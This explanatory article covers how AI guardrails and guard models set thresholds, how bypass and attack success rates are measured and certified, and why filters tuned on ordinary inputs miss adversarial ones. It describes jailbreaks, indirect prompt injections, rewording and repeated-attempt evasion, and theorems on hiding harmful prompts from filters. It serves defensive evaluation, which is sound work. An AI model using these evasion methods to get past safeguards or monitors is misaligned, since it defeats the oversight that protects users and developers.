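# Why AI guardrails tuned on ordinary inputs fail on adversarial ones, and how bypass rates are measured and certified

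## How guardrails are set and what counts as a bypass

A guardrail is a component of an AI system, or a behaviour trained into it, that blocks or refuses some inputs or outputs and lets the rest through. Most guardrails now in use protect large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers add guardrails partly because some users ask for help that the developer does not want the model to give, such as help building weapons, and partly because models increasingly process web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, which may contain instructions meant to take control of the model.

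Every guardrail makes some errors in sorting harmful text from harmless text. A stricter setting blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones, so someone has to choose a threshold, and developers mostly do so using ordinary, unaltered text. People trying to bypass the guardrail write different kinds of text. The definition of a failure affects how much the failure rate changes on those inputs and whether anyone can measure or bound it.

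### Kinds of guardrail

Some guardrails are part of the model itself. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) separates this internal safety training from external safeguards, which run alongside the model. In safety training, the developer adjusts the model with example dialogues and human ratings of its answers until it declines the requests it should. The resulting guardrail has no separate setting to adjust. The decision to refuse is part of the text the model generates, and changing it requires more training. Some developers now train models to give a safe partial answer instead of a flat refusal, which makes it harder to tell when this kind of guardrail has failed.

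A guard model is a separate classifier or language model that inspects the protected model's inputs or outputs. Many are general language models fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to apply a written content policy. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, report that Meta's Llama Guard family made up 87% of guard-model downloads from the public repository Hugging Face as of February 2025. Other guard models are far smaller, such as Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which comes in versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters. It takes at most 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning each one.

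A guard model used as an input filter can stop a request before the protected model starts on it, while one used as an output filter can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved to a third arrangement, the exchange classifier, which assesses the reply together with the request that prompted it and repeats the assessment as the reply grows (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). Anthropic's production system first runs a check that uses less compute. This check is a probe, a very small classifier that works on the numbers the protected model has already computed while generating its reply. When the probe flags an exchange, the system only sends it to a larger classifier, so the probe can flag exchanges fairly often without anyone being refused.

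The remaining kind of guardrail needs no special training. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) studies general-purpose language models that a developer turns into guardrails through the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the text being checked. In the prompt, the developer explains the policy and asks for a verdict of block or allow. This kind of judge is easy to adapt to a new policy, but small edits to the prompt can change its verdicts.

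Large developers combine these. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one model protected by trained refusals, system-level safety classifiers, and offline detection of misuse after it happens. When a biology classifier flags a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

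### Scores and thresholds

Most guard models compute a number before anything is blocked. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out the steps for a guard model built on a language model. It receives the text along with instructions about what is unsafe, and its task is to generate a label word such as "safe" or "unsafe". A language model chooses its next word by giving every candidate a raw number. Software takes the raw numbers for the two labels, call them *s* for "safe" and *u* for "unsafe", ignores all the others, and converts the pair into a probability:

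score = e^*u* / (e^*u* + e^*s*)

If *u* is 2 and *s* is 0, the score is 0.88. The scored text can be a user's message alone or a message together with the model's reply. Classifiers such as Prompt Guard produce the score directly. In Meta's demonstration, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and an openly malicious message scores 1.000. A general model acting as a judge can also produce a score. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) asked such a model whether a text contained an attack and used the probability it gave to "Yes" relative to "No", ignoring any confidence figure the model might state.

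The threshold is the score at or above which the guard model blocks. A common way to set it uses only harmless texts. Biswas ran three published detectors on a public set with 399 harmless prompts and set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores, so that about 1% of the harmless prompts fell above it. The thresholds were 0.028, 0.021 and 0.004, all far below 0.5. The first detector therefore blocks a text to which it assigns a 3% probability of being an attack. Because 1% of 399 is about four prompts, each threshold depends on a handful of unusually high scores. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used the same rule with 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, which leaves about 100 above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier more leniently,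 to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

At a rate of one percent, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day would block 10,000 of them, so developers try to lower the rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, including any harmful messages it correctly caught.

The percentile procedure uses only harmless texts. It fixes the share of that sample that the guardrail blocks, but doesn't control the share of harmful inputs that get through. A developer can instead start by limiting missed attacks. Jawad and colleagues set a ceiling on the share of attacks missed, then look for the prompt that lets the most harmless traffic through. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, deliberately including some that were very probably harmless, because it judged that a miss in that field could be catastrophic. A retrained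 classifier later cut the biology blocks by about 85% in the company's testing.

Some designs use two thresholds. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a filter named Jev immediately rejects prompts that score above the upper threshold. Prompts that score between the two thresholds go to the protected model, and Jev then checks the reply. Other guardrails offer no threshold to adjust. Kang, Chen and colleagues note in *GUARDSET-X* (2025) that commercial services such as Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail return a decision without an explicit score or confidence value. When a hosted language model acts as the judge, the provider may also withhold the probabilities, which leaves the wording of the system prompt as the main thing to adjust.

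### Two senses of "calibrated"

Writers on guardrails use the word "calibrated" in two senses. Cunningham and colleagues say they calibrated their thresholds to a 0.1% refusal rate, meaning that they chose a cut-off that produced that rate on a sample. Liu and colleagues ask whether a guard model is calibrated in the sense that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

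Calibration error measures the gap in the second sense. To calculate it, evaluators group the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts. Suppose a guard model gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 300 verdicts at 60% confidence, of which 189 (63%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 3 percentage points, so the calibration error is 6 percentage points.

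A guardrail's threshold can be well calibrated even when its probabilities are not, because a percentile threshold depends only on the order of the scores. If every score and the threshold were squared, the guard model would block exactly the same texts, but its probabilities would be quite different. Kang and colleagues saw no clear evidence that the label-word probabilities of guard models can serve as calibrated likelihoods of harm, and left score-based measures out of their comparison. Overall calibration error is an average, so harmless texts dominate it when they vastly outnumber attacks. Biswas proved that this error can come arbitrarily close to zero while the guard model is confidently wrong about every attack it misses.

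### Ordinary, unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant that must not give away how novels end. The shop sets its guard model's threshold using questions typed by the staff, such as "Does the detective survive the last chapter?" and "Do you have this in paperback?" These questions are the standard inputs, meaning the ordinary, unaltered examples used to choose the settings.

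Then the shop opens a branch in Lisbon and customers start asking questions in Portuguese. The guard model now receives text unlike the text it was tuned on. This is a natural distribution shift, because nobody is trying to fool the model. The subject can also shift, as when a guard model tuned on social-media posts has to handle legal or financial questions, two of the eight domains in the test set by Kang and colleagues.

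An adversarial distribution arises when the person writing the inputs wants the guardrail to fail. A reader whom the assistant has already refused might ask for a letter in which the detective, years later, looks back on the whole case. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, one reason such indirect requests work on trained refusals is that a model learns its general abilities from far more varied text than its safety training covers. The model can therefore handle some inputs that fall outside anything it learned to refuse. An attacker searches for those inputs, which an ordinary customer would come across only by chance.

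A jailbreak is a user input meant to get around the restrictions on what a model may produce. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in untrusted text, such as a web page or an email, so that a model processing the text follows it as though it came from the application's developer or user. NIST calls a prompt injection "indirect" when it arrives through a document or other outside source, and "direct" when the user types it in. A guardrail has to look for different things in jailbreaks and prompt injections, since an injected instruction may be harmless in its wording ("reply in French") and still hijack the model.

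### Counting failures

Suppose the bookshop tests its system with 200 messages that ask for an ending, which stand in for harmful inputs, and 1,000 that do not. These counts are invented. The assistant has also had some refusal training, so it may still refuse a message that gets past the guard model.

| | Guard model blocks | Guard model passes, assistant refuses | Guard model passes, assistant answers | Total |
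|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 24 | 16 | 200 |
| Harmless | 10 | 5 | 985 | 1,000 |

The bypass rate is the share of harmful inputs that the guardrail lets through. Here the guard model passes 24 + 16 = 40 of 200, or 20%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the protected system does what the attacker wanted, which is 16 of 200, or 8%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guardrail blocks, which is 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Customers with harmless questions get 15 refusals in total, because the assistant refuses another five. The Jev study also counted filter blocks and model refusals separately. On one set of safe prompts, the filter blocked 24 and the model behind it refused another three.

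The bypass rate is also called the false-negative rate or, in Jawad and colleagues, the missed-attack rate. Recall, the share of harmful inputs caught (80% in the table), is one minus the bypass rate. Less helpfully, some authors call the bypass rate the "attack success rate". Bassani and Sanchez do so explicitly for their adversarial tests, reasoning that an undetected unsafe prompt is itself a breach of the guardrail. This is reasonable when testing a guard model on its own, but with the counts above it would change the reported attack success rate from 8% to 20%.

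Because any such rate comes from a limited sample, researchers often report a confidence interval, which is a range computed by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For 40 misses in 200, the 95% interval is roughly 15% to 26%.

A monitor's miss matters only if the protected model then answers the request. Karne put 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and sampled eight replies to each. When the requests were worded plainly, the model answered 71 at least once and refused the other 576. Missing any of those 576 would not have produced a harmful answer, so Karne counts a request as leaked only if the monitor misses it and the model answers it. The leak rate cannot be calculated by multiplying the monitor's miss rate by the model's answer rate, because the two are not independent. Karne found that the monitors were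 worse at catching the requests that the model was willing to answer.

With prompt injection, the protected model may not follow the planted instruction. Biswas ran injected documents through two small open models that had no defence of their own, and 41% of the injections worked on one and 43% on the other. Of the injections each detector missed, 38% to 44% worked, so most misses did no damage in that setting.

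Attackers often have to disguise a request heavily to get it past a classifier, and the disguise can make the model worse at the task, so the answer they get may not be useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a hard multiple-choice science test normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two such disguises. They therefore count a reply as harmful only if it satisfies at least half as many items on a marking scheme as the reply of a model without safeguards. A laxer criterion would give a higher attack success rate for the same replies.

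## Why a rate measured on ordinary inputs does not carry over to others

Even when evaluators agree on what counts as a bypass, the rate they measure depends on which harmful inputs they test. To see how large the effect can be, suppose a guard model's scores for harmless texts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scale is arbitrary, so these scores are not probabilities. Scores for known attacks follow the same curve, but with a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 blocks 1% of the harmless texts. Because that threshold is 0.67 below the attack mean, 25% of the known attacks score below it and get through.

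Attackers then find wordings that the guard model scores lower, and the centre of their curve drops to 1. The threshold is now 1.33 above that centre, so the guard model misses 91% of the attacks.

| Centre of attack scores | Bypass rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1% |
| 2 | 63% | 1% |
| 1 | 91% | 1% |
| 0 | 99% | 1% |

The false-positive rate stays at 1% throughout, so a developer who tracks only how many ordinary customers the guard model blocks would not notice the problem. The scores of harmless texts can also shift. If the bookshop's new Portuguese-speaking customers write harmless questions whose scores centre on 1, the same threshold blocks 9% of them.

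### Two bounds on the change

A bypass rate is an average over a distribution of harmful inputs. Let *m*(*x*) be 1 if the guardrail passes the harmful input *x* and 0 if it blocks it, and let *P*(*x*) be the share of the test inputs that are *x*. The bypass rate on the test is then

B(*P*) = Σ *P*(*x*) *m*(*x*)

The developer's choices determine *m*, but the distribution of inputs depends on who writes them. If attackers draw their inputs from a distribution *Q* that differs from *P*, *m* stays the same but the bypass rate becomes B(*Q*). Two simple bounds limit how far B(*Q*) can exceed B(*P*).

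One uses the total variation distance, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. The inputs that the guardrail misses are one such set, so the bypass rate can't rise by more than this distance:

B(*Q*) ≤ B(*P*) + TV(*P*, *Q*)

For the bell curves centred on 3 and 1, the distance is 0.68. The bound is therefore 93%, close to the true 91%.

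The other bound uses the largest density ratio, *w*. If no input is more than *w* times as common under *Q* as under *P*, then no term in the sum grows by more than a factor of *w*:

B(*Q*) ≤ *w* × B(*P*)

Suppose the bookshop tests 1,000 harmful messages. In 900 of them the reader asks plainly for an ending, and in the other 100 the reader asks indirectly. The guard model misses 2 of the plain messages and 8 of the indirect ones, for a bypass rate of 1%. In actual use, half of the readers who try to get endings ask indirectly. The indirect share is then 50% instead of 10%, so the total variation distance is 0.4 and the largest ratio is 5. The first bound allows a bypass rate of up to 41%, and the second allows up to 5%. If messages of each kind are otherwise like those in the test, the true rate is 4.1%.

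The ratio bound is tighter here because the measured rate is low and the shift is moderate. It can't be applied to the bell curves, because the ratio of the shifted curve to the original grows without limit as the score falls, so no finite *w* exists.

Both bounds are uninformative when attackers use inputs that the test distribution never produces. If they switch to an encoding that was not in the test, for example, the total variation distance is 1 and the ratio is infinite, so the bounds allow any bypass rate from 0% to 100%. The test results cannot give a tighter bound, because two guardrails could give identical verdicts on every test message while one blocks every encoded message and the other passes them all. A developer who expects the measured rate to hold for encoded messages is assuming that the guard model generalises to them, which requires separate evidence.

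### Exchangeability and weighting

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a model's scores into error guarantees while assuming almost nothing about the model. To apply it to a guardrail, a developer could collect 99 attacks, score them, and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The next attack gets through only if its score is among the five lowest of the 100. If each of the 100 ranks is equally likely, the attack has at most a 5% chance of getting through, however good or bad the guard model is.

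The ranks are equally likely if the 100 attacks are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails when someone watches the guardrail block earlier attempts and then writes a new attack aimed at a low score. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states that no method of this kind can guarantee its error rate under arbitrary test distributions.

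The guarantee weakens less when the data depart only mildly from exchangeability. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) weights each calibration example and bounds the loss in the guarantee by a weighted sum of total variation distances. A developer might give last month's attacks more weight than last year's. The proof in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) measures how much the distribution of the data changes when a calibration example and the new example trade places. Under exchangeability, the distribution doesn't change, so the loss is zero.

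These distances are hard to use in practice. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* points out that estimating total variation is impractical without knowing the two densities, and nobody knows the density of attackers' prompts. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the shares of scores below each possible cut-off. In one example there, the total variation bound allows a loss of 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't fall by more than 1, while the newer bound still supports a 90% guarantee. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the natural choice for a guardrail with a single threshold. However, it is also 0.68 for the two bell curves, so it gives no improvement there, and estimating it takes a sample of the attackers' scores, which a developer gets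 only once the attacks have arrived.

If the developer knows the shift, weighting the test messages can correct the measured rate. In the bookshop's test, each plain message should count 0.56 times (50% divided by 90%) and each indirect message five times. The weighted bypass rate is 4.1%, which is correct. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, however. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted messages carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

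Weighting cannot account for kinds of messages that are missing from the test. It also works only if the indirect messages in the test resemble the ones attackers send. If the staff wrote gentle hints and the attackers write elaborate fictional letters, weighting "indirect" messages by their correct share still gives the wrong rate. Attackers also change what they send once the developer changes the threshold, so weights that were right before may be wrong afterward.

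### What an average over attack types hides

Suppose a test covers ten perturbation types in equal numbers, and a guardrail misses 0.1% of the attacks in each of nine types and 20% in the tenth. Its pooled bypass rate is 2.1%. A second guardrail that misses 2.1% of every type has the same pooled rate, but an attacker who can choose the type succeeds nearly ten times as often against the first.

The ratio bound allows for this. Moving from an even mixture of attack types to a single type makes that type ten times as common, so the bypass rate could reach 21%. We can't tell from the pooled rate alone whether it will. The pooled rate also depends on the mix of attacks in the test. If only 1% of them belonged to the weak type, the pooled rate would be 0.3%, even though the guardrail would be just as weak against that type.

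One remedy is to treat each type of input as a group and measure its error rate separately. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* derives a guarantee that the stated error rate holds within each group, not just on average, when the method ranks a new example only against calibration examples from its own group. Each group then needs a large enough sample. An attacker can still look for a weak subtype inside a group with a good average, or for a type that nobody listed.

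### Repeated attempts

Most attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, the developer would need a bypass rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

The same 1% bypass rate can arise in different ways. Suppose 1% of harmful requests always get through and the other 99% never do. An attacker who repeats one request 100 times then has a 1% chance of success, the same as after a single attempt. Now suppose half of the requests have a 2% chance of getting through on each attempt and the rest have none. The chance of success over 100 attempts is then 43%. A test that tries every request once gives 1% in each case, so evaluators have to repeat the same requests to tell the cases apart.

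Which case is closer depends on the guardrail. A guard model normally gives an identical text the same score each time, so the attacker has to change the text to gain anything. A protected model usually picks its words partly at random, so a model trained to refuse a request may still comply on a later try. If the average chance of success is fixed and attempts are independent, blind repetition succeeds at most 63% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal can exceed this, because their chance per attempt rises.

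### The statistical argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

The bounds above leave open whether a guardrail could have a bypass rate of zero on every input. Two groups of researchers have proved, under stated assumptions, that certain kinds of guardrail cannot.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) analyse trained refusals by splitting a prompt into a concept (the information it asks about) and a query (the wording around it). The attacker may change only the query. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a jailbreak succeeds if the probabilities of the harmful answers add up to at least some small threshold *p*. At that threshold, an attacker would need about 1/*p* calls, on average, to get one harmful answer.

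The argument needs these assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query only changes their probabilities.
- Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but does not remove them, and the model still gives meaningful answers.
- By rewording the query, the attacker can move the answer probabilities some distance ε towards the harmful region.

Su and colleagues then prove that the attacker can find a jailbreak with probability at least

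1 − γ × (1 − Φ(*a*))

Here Φ(*a*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *a*, and *a* rises with ε and with the number of harmful answers available. γ measures how densely safety training has concentrated models in the part of the safe region that the attacker cannot push them out of, compared with an even spread over all possibilities. If Φ(*a*) is 0.99 and γ is 1, a jailbreak exists with probability at least 99%. If γ is 100, the bound falls to zero and gives no information. The probability is over random draws of the trained model, so it is not an attack success rate. The word "unavoidable" in the theorem's title is a stronger claim than the formula supports.

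The argument depends on whether safety training can produce that concentration. Su and colleagues expect the safe region to be small, because a harmful topic allows more harmful answers than people can match with hand-written safe ones. To support the assumption that harmful answers survive training, they cite experiments in which researchers extracted such answers from safety-trained models by changing only how the software samples words. The assumption is plausible for a model that learned the harmful material and then learned to decline, but it would fail for one that never learned the material.

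Su and colleagues' own experiment shows that the attack success rate can still be reduced. Standard preference training penalises a model for moving far from its earlier version, and they argue that this penalty also preserves the earlier version's harmful answers. They changed the penalty so that, on harmful prompts, it compares the model with the earlier version's answer to the same prompt with a safety prefix added. Average attack success across 11 test methods fell from 42.0% to 36.95% on the HarmBench test set and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench, while a score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The theorem also does not cover external guard models, which could catch harmful answers that the protected model produces.

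### The cryptographic argument against external filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on external filters. Its main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the harmless ones.

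The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed number of sequential steps to solve, even with extra processors. In outline, the harmful request sits behind a computation that the model has time to finish and the filter does not. If a filter cannot distinguish these attacks from the harmless prompts and passes 99% of the harmless prompts, it also passes about 99% of the attacks. This case is the bottom row of the bell-curve table, where the attack scores have the same distribution as the harmless ones.

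The theorem establishes that such a model exists, using one built for the proof with a special mode for solving hidden puzzles. The researchers concede in the 2025 version that its behaviour may be contrived. In the later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) defend the choice by arguing that a filter built without access to a model's internals should work with any model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against a universal guarantee, but it gives no bypass rate for any particular product. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) introduced the work by claiming that systems like this "can never be completely safe", which is more than the theorem proves.

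"Significantly faster" also has a technical meaning. If the puzzle takes *t* steps, the proof typically covers filters limited to *t*^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. For example, if the puzzle takes a trillion steps and ε is one half, the filter is limited to a million. Ball and colleagues note that real guard models, such as the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, are much smaller than the models they protect. But if a guard model has a tenth of the protected model's computing power, the gap is far smaller than the one in this example, and the theorem may not apply.

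A companion theorem covers output filters, including filters with more computing power than the model. It assumes a kind of harm that takes more computation to recognise than the filter has. The researchers give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain clients. They accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, as when the bookshop's assistant names the murderer.

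Developers can still give the filter computing power comparable to the model's, or let it see the model's internals, which the researchers recommend. Anthropic's probe uses those internals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, though this doesn't prove that the probe works. The theorem also may not apply to a service with a narrow purpose, because it requires varied harmless prompts. If the bookshop accepted only 20 fixed questions, its filter could reject everything else.

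### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still stand

The theorem on input filters depends on the security of time-lock puzzles. According to Lai and Malavolta (2024), in *Lattice-Based Timed Cryptography*, virtually all efficient constructions in timed cryptography rely on the assumption that nobody can speed up repeated squaring by running it in parallel, which they call a "single point of failure". The original puzzle squares modulo an RSA number, the product of two large secret primes, so anyone who can factor that number can take a shortcut. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) describes an alternative that avoids number theory, as well as proved limits on building time-lock puzzles from idealised hash functions.

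Related assumptions have already failed. Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024) showed that parallel computing can speed up exponentiation in large finite fields, a calculation related to the RSA one used in several proposed delay functions. *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work* refuted an assumption proposed for delay functions based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Neither result breaks the RSA version.

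Quantum computers would break it, so Ball and colleagues point to newer puzzles built on a lattice problem called Learning With Errors. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, using the attack against current standards would take far more computation than is practical. Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without that structure, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for their security.

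On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two sources told the Financial Times that RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA, had not been broken. Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, denies that the field's foundations are crumbling. She is one of the researchers behind the filtering theorem and also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

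On the public evidence, the RSA-based puzzle still stands, but outsiders cannot check whether the undisclosed weaknesses affect it. If the puzzle failed, the theorem would lose its support, but that would not show that fast filters work. One variant in the 2025 version would still hold because it needs no unproven assumption. In that variant, a model and an attacker that share a secret key can hide a single harmful prompt from every filter. This requires the model to cooperate with the attacker.

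## Experiments that keep a threshold fixed while the inputs change

Experiments are needed to measure how far a bypass rate actually moves when the inputs change, because the bounds above only limit how far it can move. A direct test is to set a guard model's threshold on one kind of text, then run the model on other kinds without changing the threshold. Biswas did this with the three detectors mentioned earlier: ProtectAI-v2 (a small prompt-injection classifier from the company ProtectAI) and the 86M and 22M versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each one to block about 1% of harmless prompts.

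### One threshold, five sets of inputs

The public collection that Biswas used to set the thresholds consists of direct prompts, which stand alone instead of sitting inside a document. It also contains 263 attacks, so it gives a miss rate before any shift. The thresholds then stayed fixed for four other sets:

- 60 emails and tables with a scam or misinformation inserted
- 150 emails and tables with a "hijack", an inserted instruction that changes the form of the model's reply, for example by turning it into emoji or another language
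- 396 jailbreak prompts, with 398 harmless prompts for comparison
- 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, which test only for false positives

The emails and tables come from the BIPIA benchmark, and 778 of its documents without insertions serve as the harmless texts for the first two sets. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

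| Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 55% (48–61) | 53% (47–59) | 84% (79–88) |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65% (53–77) | 22% (12–33) | 90% (82–97) |
| Hijacks in documents | 69% (62–77) | 69% (62–77) | 97% (93–99) |
| Jailbreak prompts | 14% (10–17) | 1% (0.3–2) | 8% (6–11) |

The miss rates range from 1% to 97%. At the same threshold, the larger Prompt Guard 2 misses 1% of the jailbreak prompts and 69% of the hijacks, so no single bypass rate describes its performance. Biswas attributes the good results on jailbreak prompts to how closely those prompts resemble the data these detectors were built to catch.

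The change in inputs explains only part of the failure. The detectors already missed 53% to 84% of the direct attacks, which come from the same collection as the prompts used to set the thresholds. Miss rates were 13 to 16 percentage points higher on hijacks. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, the miss rate fell by more than half on scams and misinformation.

The false positive rate also changed with the type of input. ProtectAI-v2 blocked 1% of the harmless direct prompts, 40% of the harmless documents, and 46% of the harmless prompts with attack-like words. It caught only 31% of the hijacks, so it was more likely to block a harmless document than a hijacked one. The larger Prompt Guard 2 blocked about 15% of the harmless documents, and the smaller one blocked 3%.

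The confidence intervals account for the limited number of attacks, but not for uncertainty in the thresholds. The document results rest on a single benchmark, in which every insertion came at the end of the text. The inputs were also short, with a median length of 19 tokens in a sample of 250, much shorter than a typical email.

People can also disagree about which insertions count as attacks. Biswas dropped several BIPIA categories because a detector could reasonably let through an instruction such as "recommend a book". He also describes translating a response as harmless, yet translation is one of his five hijack categories and has the highest miss rate for both detectors whose results are broken down by category. Leaving it out would lower their hijack miss rates from 69% each to 64% and 66%, so including it has little effect on the result.

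### Severity, or how wrong the scores are on missed attacks

A miss rate counts every missed attack equally, whether its score was just below the threshold or close to zero. Biswas therefore also measures severity, the detector's mean confidence in the wrong answer on missed attacks. This is the average of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the detector gave that the input was an attack. A missed attack with a score of 0.01 contributes 0.99.

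Severity was between 0.990 and 0.999 for every detector and every set with at least ten misses. Biswas concludes that when these detectors miss, they "miss with near-certainty".

The low thresholds explain much of this. A missed attack must score below the threshold *t*, so its severity must exceed 1 − *t*. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, *t* is 0.004, so severity had to exceed 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, two to thirty times below their thresholds. Severity would be more informative for a detector with a threshold near 0.5.

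The low scores matter for an operator who plans to block clear attacks, pass clearly harmless texts, and send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. If "uncertain" means a score near 0.5, the reviewer would see none of these missed attacks. To catch them, the operator would have to send the reviewer texts with scores well below 0.03, where nearly all of the harmless direct prompts also fall.

### Why the overall calibration error can look healthy

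The usual calibration error pools attacks and harmless texts. Suppose evaluators bin *N* texts by their probability of attack, and bin *b* holds *n*_b texts with average score *c*_b, of which a share *a*_b are attacks. The pooled error is then

E = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |*c*_b − *a*_b|

Biswas's proof that confident misses can almost vanish from this sum has five steps:

1. Suppose the detector misses *m* attacks and gives each a score of at most *e*. Each contributes at least 1 − *e* to severity, so severity is at least 1 − *e*, however many harmless texts the test contains.
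2. Pretend for a moment that these *m* texts are harmless, keep their scores, and call the resulting pooled error *D*.
3. Now restore the true labels. If bin *b* holds *k*_b of the missed attacks, its share of attacks rises by *k*_b / *n*_b while its average score stays the same. The gap between the two therefore grows by at most *k*_b / *n*_b.
4. The bin has weight *n*_b / *N*, so it adds at most *k*_b / *N* to the pooled error. Over all bins, the missed attacks add at most *m* / *N*.
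5. The pooled error is therefore at most *D* + *m* / *N*. As the test gains harmless texts with scores near zero, both terms shrink towards zero, while severity stays where it was.

For example, suppose a bin holds 60 missed attacks and 940 harmless texts, all scoring 0.001. Attacks make up 6% of the bin and the average score is 0.1%, so the pooled error is 5.9 percentage points. Adding another 99,000 harmless texts with the same score reduces the share of attacks to 0.06% and the error to 0.04 points, but severity stays at 0.999.

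The clearest measured case is the larger Prompt Guard 2, tested on scams and misinformation in documents. Its pooled error was 0.062, which Biswas says would pass a standard calibration audit. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907, so their average score was 0.907 below the ideal score of 1. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so by the argument above they could add at most 60/838, or 0.072, to the pooled error.

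With its threshold at 0.004, this detector caught 78% of the same attacks, so the figure of 0.907 is not a miss rate. The error on attacks alone also reflects more than calibration. A useless filter that gave all 838 inputs a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated, because 7.2% of the inputs are attacks, but its error on the attacks alone would be 0.928. Neither figure can replace the miss rate at the threshold in use.

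An earlier study had already found poor calibration in guard models. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 public benchmarks in 2024 and found that most verdicts came with high confidence, often above 90%, that their accuracy did not justify. Among the six models that classify prompts, the average calibration error ranged from 14.4% to 28.5%. The model with the lowest average, WildGuard, had an error of 34.9% on jailbreak prompts even though it classified them well, with an F1 score of 92.8%. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged texts that really are attacks.)

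### Misplaced thresholds and lost discrimination

A fixed threshold can fail in two ways. Suppose that harmless texts of a new kind score between 0.1 and 0.2, attacks score between 0.3 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. The guard model misses every attack, but a threshold of 0.25 would separate the two groups perfectly. Choosing a new threshold using new data can fix this failure. If both groups instead score between 0.1 and 0.4 in the same proportions, no threshold will separate them, because the guard model's scores no longer discriminate between harmless texts and attacks.

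The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC does not depend on any threshold.

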